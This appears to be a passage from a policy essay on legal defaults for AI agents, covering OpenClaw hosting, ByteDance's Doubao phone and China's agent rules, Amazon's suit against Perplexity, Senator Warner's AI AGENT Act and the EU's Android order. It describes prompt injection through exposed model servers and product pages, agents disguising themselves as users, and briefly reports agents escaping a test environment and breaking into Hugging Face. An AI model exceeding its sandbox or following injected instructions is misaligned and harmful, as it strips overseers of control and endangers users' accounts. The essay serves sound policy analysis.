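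Such a rule could reasonably hold a company responsible for the settings of a ready-made OpenClaw server, since the company chooses them. It would have to treat companies that rent out empty machines differently, because they don't know what their customers will install. Making them responsible would require them to inspect customers' machines, which creates a privacy problem.

Repackaging can also introduce bad defaults that the original software didn't have. Nvidia's NemoClaw, for example, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) reports that NemoClaw set Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine, to accept connections from other computers without a login. An attacker could use this to plant lasting hidden instructions in the model. Nvidia had fixed the Mac and Linux versions by late August, but not the Windows one. Nvidia chose that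 setting, so it would make little sense to exempt the company from rules on defaults because OpenClaw is free.

Hosts can add protection without rewriting the agent. The United Nations University built a service for its staff around an unmodified OpenClaw. It put a login in front of the applications that agents build and an isolated browser in each user's workspace. A commercial host could do something similar and spread the cost over many customers. It could also install updates for those customers, since OpenClaw has no central way to update every copy.

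Regulating only hosts could leave some customers with less secure agents. If the rules made hosted services more expensive or harder to use, some customers would instead rent an empty server and follow an influencer's setup instructions. Hosts could reduce that risk by making safe remote access easy, which is what many of these customers want.

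## The Doubao phone and China's rules for agents

Users install OpenClaw themselves, but a phone's maker can build an agent into the operating system. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a limited number of phones with ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, built in this way. Within days, Doubao could no longer operate several of China's most popular apps. The dispute raised the question of whether the company behind an app must also agree before an agent may operate it, an issue that users' settings can't resolve.

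### An agent that taps the screen

Android normally keeps apps apart, so an assistant can order a meal only if the delivery company offers it a connection. Doubao, the agent on the new Nubia M153 phone, didn't need one. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that Doubao had a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which it could get only through ByteDance's partnership with ZTE. The agent could read the screen and press buttons as if it were the user, and banks couldn't tell its taps from their customers'.

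Some of the phone's settings were restrictive. ByteDance said it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent. Doubao's long-term memory, which stores preferences such as how someone takes their coffee, was off by default, and if users turned it on, the memories stayed on the phone. But this default limited only long-term memory, and the phone still sent an image of the screen to ByteDance's servers to plan each step of a task. An industry expert whom Sacks cites said the servers neither stored these images nor used them to train models.

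Many users were alarmed anyway. In one widely shared video, someone found their bank balance on other devices logged in to Doubao. The video didn't show how the balance got there or whether ByteDance had kept it. But someone who had left the memory setting off could reasonably have expected nothing to remain after a task.

Agents on other Chinese phones got similar access through accessibility services, which can read and press almost anything on the screen because they are designed to help people who can't easily use a touchscreen. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank linked to a Chinese media group, tested six phones and found agents using accessibility permissions to read private screens and perform actions without notifying the user. The agents could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permission off when a task ended, but others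 turned it on to hail a ride and left it on.

Six phones are too few to show how common this was. But if an agent can turn on a permission and leave it on, a law that covers only the initial setting will not protect the user for long. The law would also have to require the setting to return to "off" after each task, much as Britain's Children's Code does after each session for settings that make a child's location visible.

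### Why companies blocked the agent

In early December, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, closed unexpectedly when people used Doubao to operate it. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the agent may have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay blocked the agent, and some banking apps cut off logins and payments.

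ByteDance quickly made concessions. China Daily (2025) reported that the company would adjust what the assistant could do in certain situations, though it also called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI. GeekPark's (极客公园) *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) reports that ByteDance limited the agent's actions in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward people for activity. ByteDance imposed these limits on all users, so they were closer to bans than to restrictive defaults.

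The companies had good security reasons for blocking the agent, which critics called a "burglar". If a prompt injection led the agent to transfer money, the transfer would look to the bank like a normal payment by its customer. A shopping site would also have to decide who was responsible when an agent ordered the wrong thing, and a game company would have to distinguish the agent from cheating software.

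But the companies also had commercial reasons. At a forum in Beijing, the professor Sang Jitao said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Apps earn money from people's attention, and someone who tells an agent to buy coffee doesn't see the adverts in the app. According to Singapore Management University, its computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham has warned that agents will threaten apps' advertising and revenue by reducing the time people spend in them.

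Both explanations can be true of the same company, but their importance probably varies between companies. Banks don't depend on advertising and have a lot to lose from fraud, so security is the likelier explanation for them. Security is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps that compete with Doubao and later refused to let it operate them. In *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, Lü (吕) (2026) attributes such refusals partly to a struggle for control between agents and existing platforms.

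### A default for app companies

ByteDance took a different approach with its second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which went on sale to the public on 16 September 2026. Two days earlier, ByteDance had published a protocol that lets app developers allow or refuse automated operation for a whole app, particular pages or particular actions. A shop could let the agent search for products but not place orders, for example.

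In the protocol, ByteDance also set a default for developers who did not respond, which would change from opt-in to opt-out. For the first 30 days, the agent would operate other companies' apps only if their developers had agreed. After 14 October, it would gradually begin operating the rest, depending on their level of risk, unless their developers had refused.

By the end of 14 October, the published list of refusals had reached 155 apps. GeekPark counted 66 from Tencent, 23 from Alibaba, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery company Meituan. Several banks and China's three largest telecom operators also refused. The list covers a tiny share of all Chinese apps, but it includes many that people use every day. As with the Dutch organ donor register, developers who had not refused had not necessarily agreed, since a small developer might never have heard of the protocol.

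TMTPost's (钛媒体) article *二代豆包手机，给“微信美团淘宝们”留了30天冷静期* collects test results from the first days after the phone's release. They show how much the refusals and the 30-day default limited the phone.

| Task | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| Order coffee through Taobao's delivery service or the retailer JD | It could not operate either and suggested a service linked to Douyin, ByteDance's video app |
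| Order coffee through a service it could use | It reached the payment page for an 11.84-yuan latte, then left the user to pay |
| Order a meal through Meituan | It opened the app but could not continue |
| Hail a car through Didi | It completed the request, and the user confirmed the order |
| Buy a plane ticket | It searched and compared options but stopped before the purchase |
| Reply to a WeChat message | It opened the app but could not continue |

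The phone may be able to do more now that the default for app companies has changed. But ByteDance itself chose to make users pay by hand, and that seems sensible. The user sees the amount and acts once per purchase, so approval fatigue should be much less of a problem than it was in Claude Code.

The coffee test also shows why ByteDance is not a neutral defender of users' rights. TMTPost found that the agent had the fullest access to ByteDance's own apps, and when it couldn't use a competitor's service, it recommended one linked to Douyin. Sacks reports that some Chinese commentators have proposed treating agents as gatekeepers under competition law. This could stop Doubao from steering shoppers to ByteDance's own store.

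### Whether the user's permission is enough

Under two-sided authorisation, an agent needs permission from both the user and the company behind the app. ByteDance's first phone relied on the user's permission alone. The second phone lets app companies refuse, but treats silence as agreement after the first 30 days.

The case for relying on the user's permission is that an agent does only what the user could do by hand. Someone who may open Taobao, compare prices and buy a kettle should be able to ask an assistant to do it. Sacks argues similarly that the data belongs to the phone's owner, who has already told the agent to act. If app companies have a veto, they can stop people from using an agent to compare prices across shops, or decide whose agent people use. No setting on the phone can override such a refusal, so for the user it works like a ban.

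The case for requiring the app company's permission too is that an agent can harm others besides the user. A bank may have to cover a fraudulent transfer, and a shop has to deal with mistaken orders. An agent with access to a user's chats or email can also read other people's messages. But neither the user nor WeChat can consent on behalf of the user's friends, so their privacy is a better argument for limiting what any agent may read or keep, whether or not the app company has approved it.

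Tencent evidently doesn't object to all agents. Its customer service told a user that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo to let their assistants use some of its functions, according to TMTPost. Honor's assistant could already start calls and send messages to chosen friends. This gives some support to the view that Tencent was defending its market position against ByteDance.

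But a dedicated connection can also be safer than an agent that taps the screen. It can let an assistant send a message without seeing the user's other chats, and let WeChat recognise that an agent sent it. A fairer test of Tencent's motives would be whether it offered ByteDance the same connection on the same terms. If ByteDance accepted the same limits as Honor and Tencent still refused, security would be a much weaker explanation for the refusal.

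Permission could also depend on the action. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University recommends standards under which Doubao would stop and return control to the user when it recognises a riskier action, such as a transfer. That would deal with much of the fraud risk without giving app companies a veto over searching or comparing prices. The companies would still need a reliable way to identify the agent, because a bank can't apply different rules to an agent that looks exactly like its customer.

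### Official guidance in China

The Chinese government did not immediately intervene. Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the first phone before deciding what to do. TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026) reports that the second phone received network approval on 1 September 2026. The authorities were therefore willing to let an agent with this kind of access go on general sale.

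OpenClaw, which by default ran commands without asking, drew official warnings in March 2026. From 31 March to 15 April, China's national committee for information security standards consulted on guidelines for deploying and using such agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). The committee's practice guidelines are technical advice, not law. The China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会) had already published a standard on the security of agents' actions, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), in October 2025, but association standards are also voluntary.

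On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a broader policy, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists phone assistants first among the products that prompted the policy, but doesn't name ByteDance. The agency says agents' autonomy and high level of access have created risks of privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

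Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the Opinions in full. The sixth of their 38 items calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make itself. Users must have the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them. Agents must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

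The Opinions don't assign particular actions to any of the three classes. For a coffee order, one possible division would reserve entering the payment password for the user, require authorisation to place the order, and let the agent choose which café to check first. The Opinions also don't specify whether users must authorise each action separately or can give permission once for everything that follows, so Matt Robb's "always allow" might count as authorisation. The three classes therefore don't amount to a mandated default. To create one, a regulator would have to say which actions belong in each class and what happens if the user never makes a choice.

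The Opinions don't settle the dispute between ByteDance and the app companies either. The sixth item mentions only the user's authorisation. Another item encourages app companies and device makers to explore "mutually beneficial cooperation models", which leaves them to bargain. Companies like Tencent have a strong bargaining position, because few people in China would buy a phone that couldn't run WeChat.

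### What is binding

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the Opinions as guidelines, which fits their content. They contain no effective date or penalties, and most items set out what authorities or industry should develop. They support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but those standards have yet to be written. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to impose measures such as registration, testing and recalls under existing laws and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies assessing themselves, reporting information and following industry rules.

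It is unclear where a phone assistant belongs in this scheme. Ordering coffee seems low-risk, but the same agent may be able to open a banking app. A company that classified the whole assistant by its most common use would overlook its most dangerous access, while classifying it by that access would put a coffee order under the rules for finance. Applying the stricter rules to particular permissions would make more sense.

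Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that interim measures on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, came into force on 15 July 2026. At least one account mistakenly gives that date for when the Opinions became enforceable. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as customer service, so an agent that only orders coffee would also be outside them. The measures and the Opinions are easy to confuse, and Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups them together as part of a milestone in July 2026.

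Like the European law it was modelled on, China's data protection law already limits companies that make agents to the data they need for a stated purpose. Wang Yuan, a Chinese data law scholar, argues that this rule is hard to apply because companies can't know an agent's final purpose when they collect the data. Wang recommends letting users adjust their consent as tasks change and deleting data automatically after a set time, but warns that too many pop-ups would make consent ineffective. This warning is consistent with what Anthropic found when it tested attention to approval prompts.

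A general rule that agents must start with their access switched off would conflict with the government's other aims. The government wants more than 70% of the country to use new smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027, and the Opinions explicitly promote agents that work across apps. Geopolitechs describes this approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

Binding rules may still follow. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI law. A law could turn the three classes of decision into specific duties. For example, it could require the user to make every payment by hand, as ByteDance's second phone already does.

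### Microsoft's choice to start with agents off

Microsoft, which controls Windows, has also had to decide how much of a user's screen and files its AI features should reach by default. In May 2024 it announced Recall, which saves images of the screen every few seconds so that people can search for things they saw earlier, and planned to turn it on by default on a new range of laptops. Security researchers then showed that malicious software could easily read the saved data. In June Microsoft made Recall opt-in, added stronger protection for the data and postponed the release. Recall did not reach the general public until April 2025.

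Microsoft was more cautious when it began testing agents in Windows in late 2025. The features were off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on. Microsoft warned users that prompt injection could lead an agent to leak data or install malicious software. No law specifically required this default, but Microsoft had learned from the criticism of Recall that a permissive default could hurt the company.

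The administrator of a home computer is usually its owner, so the switch does little to stop someone who wants the features. Microsoft's other precaution may matter more in the long run. It gave each agent its own Windows account so that the system could limit and record the agent's actions separately from the user's. Chinese banks couldn't distinguish Doubao's actions from the user's when it tapped the screen.

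## Laws that would open platforms to agents

Tencent and Alibaba could keep Doubao out of their apps because no law required them to let it in. In July 2026 a US senator introduced a bill that would require large platforms to admit agents, and the European Union ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants. Both measures affect whether a regulator can restrict what agents may do without helping the platforms' own agents, though neither is mainly about defaults.

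### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. According to a court description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

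Amazon's default was to refuse agents it had not approved. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's traffic that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar Californian law.

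Like the Doubao phone, the case raised the question of whether the user's permission is enough. In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued.

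The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August, without ending the lawsuit. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and did not rule out liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

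The ruling makes it harder for Amazon to enforce its default in court, but it doesn't require Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon can still block the agent if it can detect it. Agent providers therefore have a reason to make their agents look like ordinary customers, which was the banks' complaint about Doubao. The court's reasoning may not protect an agent that logs in from its provider's servers while the user is asleep.

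### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft published in June, would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent. The agent could shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

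The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it connected its own agent, it would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent connection. It could charge for unusually heavy use by agents, but only in proportion to the cost and risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the interface as a separate "door", through which a platform can recognise an agent, apply security rules to it and block it if necessary.

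Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before using the interface. In *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), Warner says registration is meant to stop malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Warner cites the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it.

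However, the June draft doesn't require the check to happen before an agent starts work. It lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it meets the rules, and gives the FTC or an independent certifier 180 days to evaluate it. The draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so someone who wanted OpenClaw to use a shop's interface would apparently have to register with the FTC.

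Registered agents would owe their users duties similar to those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent must protect the user's data and act with ordinary care and skill. It must not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It must record its actions as it takes them and show the user the record on request. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads these duties as covering platforms' own agents too.

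The duty to respect reasonable expectations might have covered Matt Robb's keyboard sale. Robb expected Muse to check with him before giving out his address, and under the draft Meta couldn't have avoided the duty by pointing to its terms of service or a permission he had clicked. But the draft gives users no right to sue, so Robb would have had to complain to the FTC after the buyer already had his address.

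### Which defaults the bill would set

The bill fixes some defaults and bans some practices outright, but leaves open most of what a user would see on a settings page.

| Matter | What the June draft provides | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent may act for a user | Only if the user has expressly authorised it | Restrictive default |
| Passing the user's authority to another company's agent | Only with the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation | Restrictive default |
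| Records of what the agent did | Kept unless the user has had them deleted | Protective default |
| Using the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale | Forbidden even if the user consents | Ban |
| How much one authorisation may cover | It must be "scope-limited", but the draft sets no limit | Left open |
| How long an authorisation lasts | Until the user revokes it | Left open |
| Approval before each purchase | Not mentioned | Left open |

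A single permission to do anything on a particular website until further notice might therefore satisfy the law. The draft would allow, but not require, the FTC to be stricter by setting the scope of access for particular kinds of business based on the risks to privacy, money and safety.

The ban on secondary uses of data may do more than the defaults because, like the cap on over-limit credit card fees, it reduces what a provider gains when users switch away from the defaults. According to Warner's explanation, the ban would still allow adverts based on what the user is doing at the time, and even commissions from sellers if the agent doesn't put them ahead of the user's interests. A provider that earns commissions would therefore still gain when users give its agent wider permission to buy.

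Technical standards would determine how well the limits work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify or write standards for "scope-limited and revocable delegation credentials", which are digital passes that specify what an agent may do. For example, a pass might let an agent search a shop and spend up to $50 before Friday. The agent would present the pass with each request, and the shop's software would refuse a $60 order even if a prompt injection had caused the agent to place it. The user could also cancel the pass at the shop without relying on the agent to stop.

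Goodman doubts that the technology is ready for the bill, partly because nobody can yet produce a reliable account of why an agent did something. But the draft requires records of an agent's actions, not its reasons. A list of purchases and messages is feasible and would often be enough to reveal a mistake. Goodman also warns that the registration scheme may depend on the FTC being more independent than it is, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies.

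Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive room than they expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent provider. This matters for defaults because a provider that had to cover such losses would have its own reason to make the agent ask before booking.

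Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists no other sponsor and shows the bill pending in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The EU's order on Android

The EU already has an equal-access law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open certain features to competitors. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains what Google must do for rival AI assistants under a decision of 16 July 2026. About 60% of European mobile users have phones that run Google's Android. Google's own assistant, Gemini, can operate other apps in a background window and suggest actions based on what is on the screen, but assistants that users install themselves mostly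 can't.

The decision covers 11 Android features. Competitors' assistants will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, read the screen with the user's consent, and carry out tasks in other apps. Google must provide nearly all of this free of charge by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Google's solutions must not involve "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or "additional user friction". Users must still be able to consent to each feature, so Google doesn't have to give every assistant broad access from the start. Competitors get access to the microphone, camera and screen under the same consent conditions as Google. Google can therefore ask users a strict question about letting a competing assistant read the screen, provided it asks the same question about Gemini.

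The Commission also allowed extra security conditions for five sensitive features:

- operating other apps by imitating the user
- carrying out tasks that other apps have made available to assistants
- changing system settings
- reading data that apps store on the phone
- making suggestions based on the user's situation

Google may limit these to assistants that meet objective privacy and security standards. It must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and start accepting applications that day. Google and independent certifiers will assess the applicants, with a decision due within four weeks.

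Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this returns too much control to Google, because the five features are almost exactly the ones a rival assistant most needs. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard for anyone else to verify. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious harm. In an earlier decision about connecting devices to iPhones, the Commission had refused to let Apple choose which companies would benefit. The article suggests that the Commission most likely changed its approach because it thinks agents are riskier than headphones and watches.

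Google considers the order unsafe even with these conditions. It warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails and could lead to a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). It also complained that the Commission's rulings "discount extensive evidence of user harm", Foo reported for Reuters. Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, but an appeal does not by itself suspend the order.

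### Five extra steps for a new shopping agent

Suppose a large online shop has its own shopping agent, which can already read customers' past orders and place new ones. The shop blocks every other agent until the customer changes a setting. A start-up has launched a competing agent that compares prices across shops. Both agents must ask the customer before they spend money.

| Step before the first purchase | New agent | Shop's own agent | Either agent under an equal rule |
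|---|---|---|---|
| Find the settings page and admit outside agents | Yes | No | No |
| Choose the agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enter the account password again | Yes | No | Yes |
| Let the agent read past orders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Let the agent place orders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approve the purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total steps | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The new agent needs five extra steps. If one customer in ten gave up at each step, 59 out of 100 would reach the final approval, compared with all 100 for the shop's agent. The dropout rate is invented, and people who badly wanted the new agent would persist, but small obstacles can add up to a large commercial advantage. Each step is also easy to defend as a security measure.

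A rule that treated agents equally would start the shop's own agent with the same access as any other and make customers grant further access through the same screens. At the same dropout rate, 66 out of 100 customers would then reach the final approval with either agent. This would remove the shop's advantage by making its agent less convenient. The rule could instead give the new agent the same initial access as the shop's agent, so that customers needed only one step with either, but the new agent could then read people's orders before they had decided anything. Putting the choice of agent and the two permissions on one page, with both permissions off by default, would save time without granting access in advance.

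The shop already has the customer's order history, while the start-up would receive it for the first time, so it would be fair to warn customers that their data was going to another company. But the power to spend money is new for both agents, so there is no similar reason to ask customers about only one of them.

Warner's bill might not prevent the unequal version. An interface could count as "functionally equivalent" if it carries out the same tasks, no matter how many screens the customer has to pass first. The draft also forbids changes that unreasonably undermine agents' access, but a shop might have had the five steps from the start, so they wouldn't be a change. The start-up could still argue that the terms were unfair. The EU's ban on additional friction would apply more directly.

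An equal rule for new customers would also let the shop's agent keep the permissions it had already collected. A regulator could require the shop to ask those customers again, but many would probably keep what they had, just as most Google users stayed with Google when researchers made it easy to switch search engines.

### Security risks and the power to exclude

Opening a platform to agents gives attackers more targets. An agent provider with access to millions of accounts at several shops, banks and social networks is a more valuable target than any one customer. A seller could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a product page to steer every agent that reads it.

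On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agents exploited numerous flaws in the site's systems, and the incident raises the question of how much compulsory access would expose platforms to attack. But the agents got in without an official interface, so the incident is better evidence that platforms need strong security anyway than that an interface for registered agents would make them much less secure.

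More assistants wouldn't necessarily mean more victims. Suppose 100 million people use one assistant with a 1% chance of a serious breach each year. If 20 equally secure assistants shared those users, the chance of at least one breach would rise to about 18%, but each breach would affect 5 million people instead of 100 million. The expected number of victims would be 1 million a year in both cases. Google's objection therefore depends on newcomers being less secure than Gemini. That's plausible for a small company without a security team but less so for a large competitor, and a good certification test could tell them apart.

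Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argue in *The DMA Compliance Trap* that the EU is regulating AI "into insecurity". They wrote in April, before the Commission added the certification scheme, which answers part of their objection. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the draft order would regulate Google like a public utility and reduce incentives to innovate. Google would have to give competitors any new function of the 11 features as soon as its own services get it, so it would gain less from inventing one. But developers of competing assistants have little reason to invest in functions that Android won't let them use.

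The case against letting platforms refuse agents is that they can use security as a pretext for protecting their own products. Outsiders often can't tell whether a shop refuses an agent because it fears fraud or because the agent would find a lower price elsewhere. Platforms can also favour partners that don't threaten them, as Tencent may have done when it worked with several phone makers but not ByteDance.

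Goodman compares Warner's bill with a 1968 decision that encouraged competition and innovation by making American telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. The comparison supports equal access, but agents need stricter conditions than telephones did because a badly made agent could empty its owner's bank account.

Refusing agents can also make a platform less safe, because an agent that imitates its user, as Comet and Doubao did, is harder to limit than one that uses an official interface. Opening a platform to agents may therefore improve security if they would otherwise enter by pretending to be people.

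### Requiring strict defaults and equal access together

Strict defaults and equal access are compatible in principle. A strict default limits what an agent may do before the user grants it more access, while equal access determines which agents may ask for more. A law could let any qualified agent ask, and require all of them, including the platform's own, to start with the same limited access.

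The harder conflict is over who qualifies for access. A demanding security test keeps out dangerous agents, but it costs a small company as much as a large one. A $200,000 assessment would come to two cents per user for an agent with 10 million users and $2 per user for one with 100,000. Regulators could reduce the cost for small providers by matching the test to the access an agent requests. An agent that only searches and compares prices could pass a simple check, and would need the full assessment only before making payments. Small providers could then enter the market with the least dangerous permissions.

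Who judges an agent's security matters as much as the standard it must meet. Warner's draft lets platforms write their own security standards, within limits, and refuse agents that fail them. The platform must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider can appeal, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, and a start-up could run out of money while waiting. The EU sets a four-week limit for certification but lets Google appoint the appeal body. An independent judge with a fixed deadline would be fairer than either arrangement.

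Platforms also need to act quickly when an agent is causing harm, since an attack could spread to many accounts before a regulator reviewed a complaint. It is therefore reasonable to let platforms suspend an agent in an emergency, but the suspension should expire after a short time unless an independent body confirms it. Otherwise a platform could use suspensions to shut out a competitor during the busiest shopping week of the year.

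Requiring the platform's own agent to pass the same test would discourage the platform from making the test stricter than necessary. If Google demanded a level of protection against prompt injection that Gemini couldn't meet, it would have to improve Gemini or relax the test.

No such scheme will work if agents can easily avoid it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user on the platform. If the official interface allows much less than the ordinary website, or takes many more steps to set up, providers will have reason to keep using the browser. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Amazon would find it hard to stop them with the computer fraud law, and it is unclear whether the bill's duties of loyalty and record-keeping would apply to them.

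## Which agent defaults could be required

Even if a law treated every agent equally, regulators would still have to decide how much access agents should start with. Governments and security agencies have published plenty of advice on this, but almost none of it is binding.

### What official bodies advise

On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They say an agent's credentials should expire when the job is done, and that an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is unsure. They also want people,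 not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

One example is an agent that installs security patches and can change files across a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. Narrower file access would have helped, but an approval prompt would not have if the insider answered it.

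In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice. Taken literally, it would stop people from connecting an agent to a mailbox or a bank card, which is much of what consumer agents are for. So a regulator couldn't turn the advice into law as written.

Singapore's advice allows agents more autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need and having a person approve irreversible actions such as payments, permanent deletion and sending messages. But it calls constant human oversight of everything an agent does "impractical at scale". It also advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, and to check regularly that the people answering them still catch mistakes.

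The Singapore government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance for organisations. In *Agentic AI security risks* (2026), the law firm Freshfields found similar advice in Hong Kong and New South Wales and called such non-binding guidance a "sticking plaster".

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on human oversight have not yet taken effect. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor how they work, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months (European Union, 2024).

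In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both articles, leaving their wording unchanged. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Many agents may fall outside these duties because the high-risk category depends largely on a system's intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that draft guidelines from the European Commission would narrow this gap. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if high-risk uses were still foreseeable. A shopping agent would probably still fall outside the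 category, but a general assistant that could screen job applicants might not. Article 26 also doesn't apply to people who use an agent for purely personal purposes.

Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. A provider can comply with Article 14 by specifying oversight measures for its customers to carry out, but the Act doesn't clearly require customers to carry them out. The researchers also doubt that people can follow an agent's actions in real time or always reverse them. Neither article covers how much access an agent should start with.

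Seven more specific defaults are worth considering. In each case, the user or an administrator could still change the setting.

### Logins and limited access

A rule on remote access could read: "An agent must refuse connections from other devices until the person connecting has logged in with a strong, unique credential." An inspector would install the agent, including any official container version, and try to open its control page from a second computer. The inspector should also try connecting through an intermediate program, because that setup left some OpenClaw owners' agents without login protection.

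Requiring a login by default would stop strangers from taking over an agent and every account connected to it. Setup would take users about a minute longer, and competition would hardly be affected, since cloud services already have logins and OpenClaw's developers have added one. A provider could technically comply while putting a "turn off login" button in the error message that appears when a connection fails, so the law would also need to govern how users can turn the default off.

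Least privilege is harder to turn into a rule, because an inspector cannot say exactly what access a task needs. A testable version would limit an agent to the folders and accounts that the user has selected, with none selected at the start. The inspector could put marked files outside the selected folder, give the agent a task that those files would make easier, and see whether the agent opens them.

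The rule would limit how much a mistake or a prompt injection could expose. Without it, excess access tends to persist. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of cloud services, in which users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they had. They also cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

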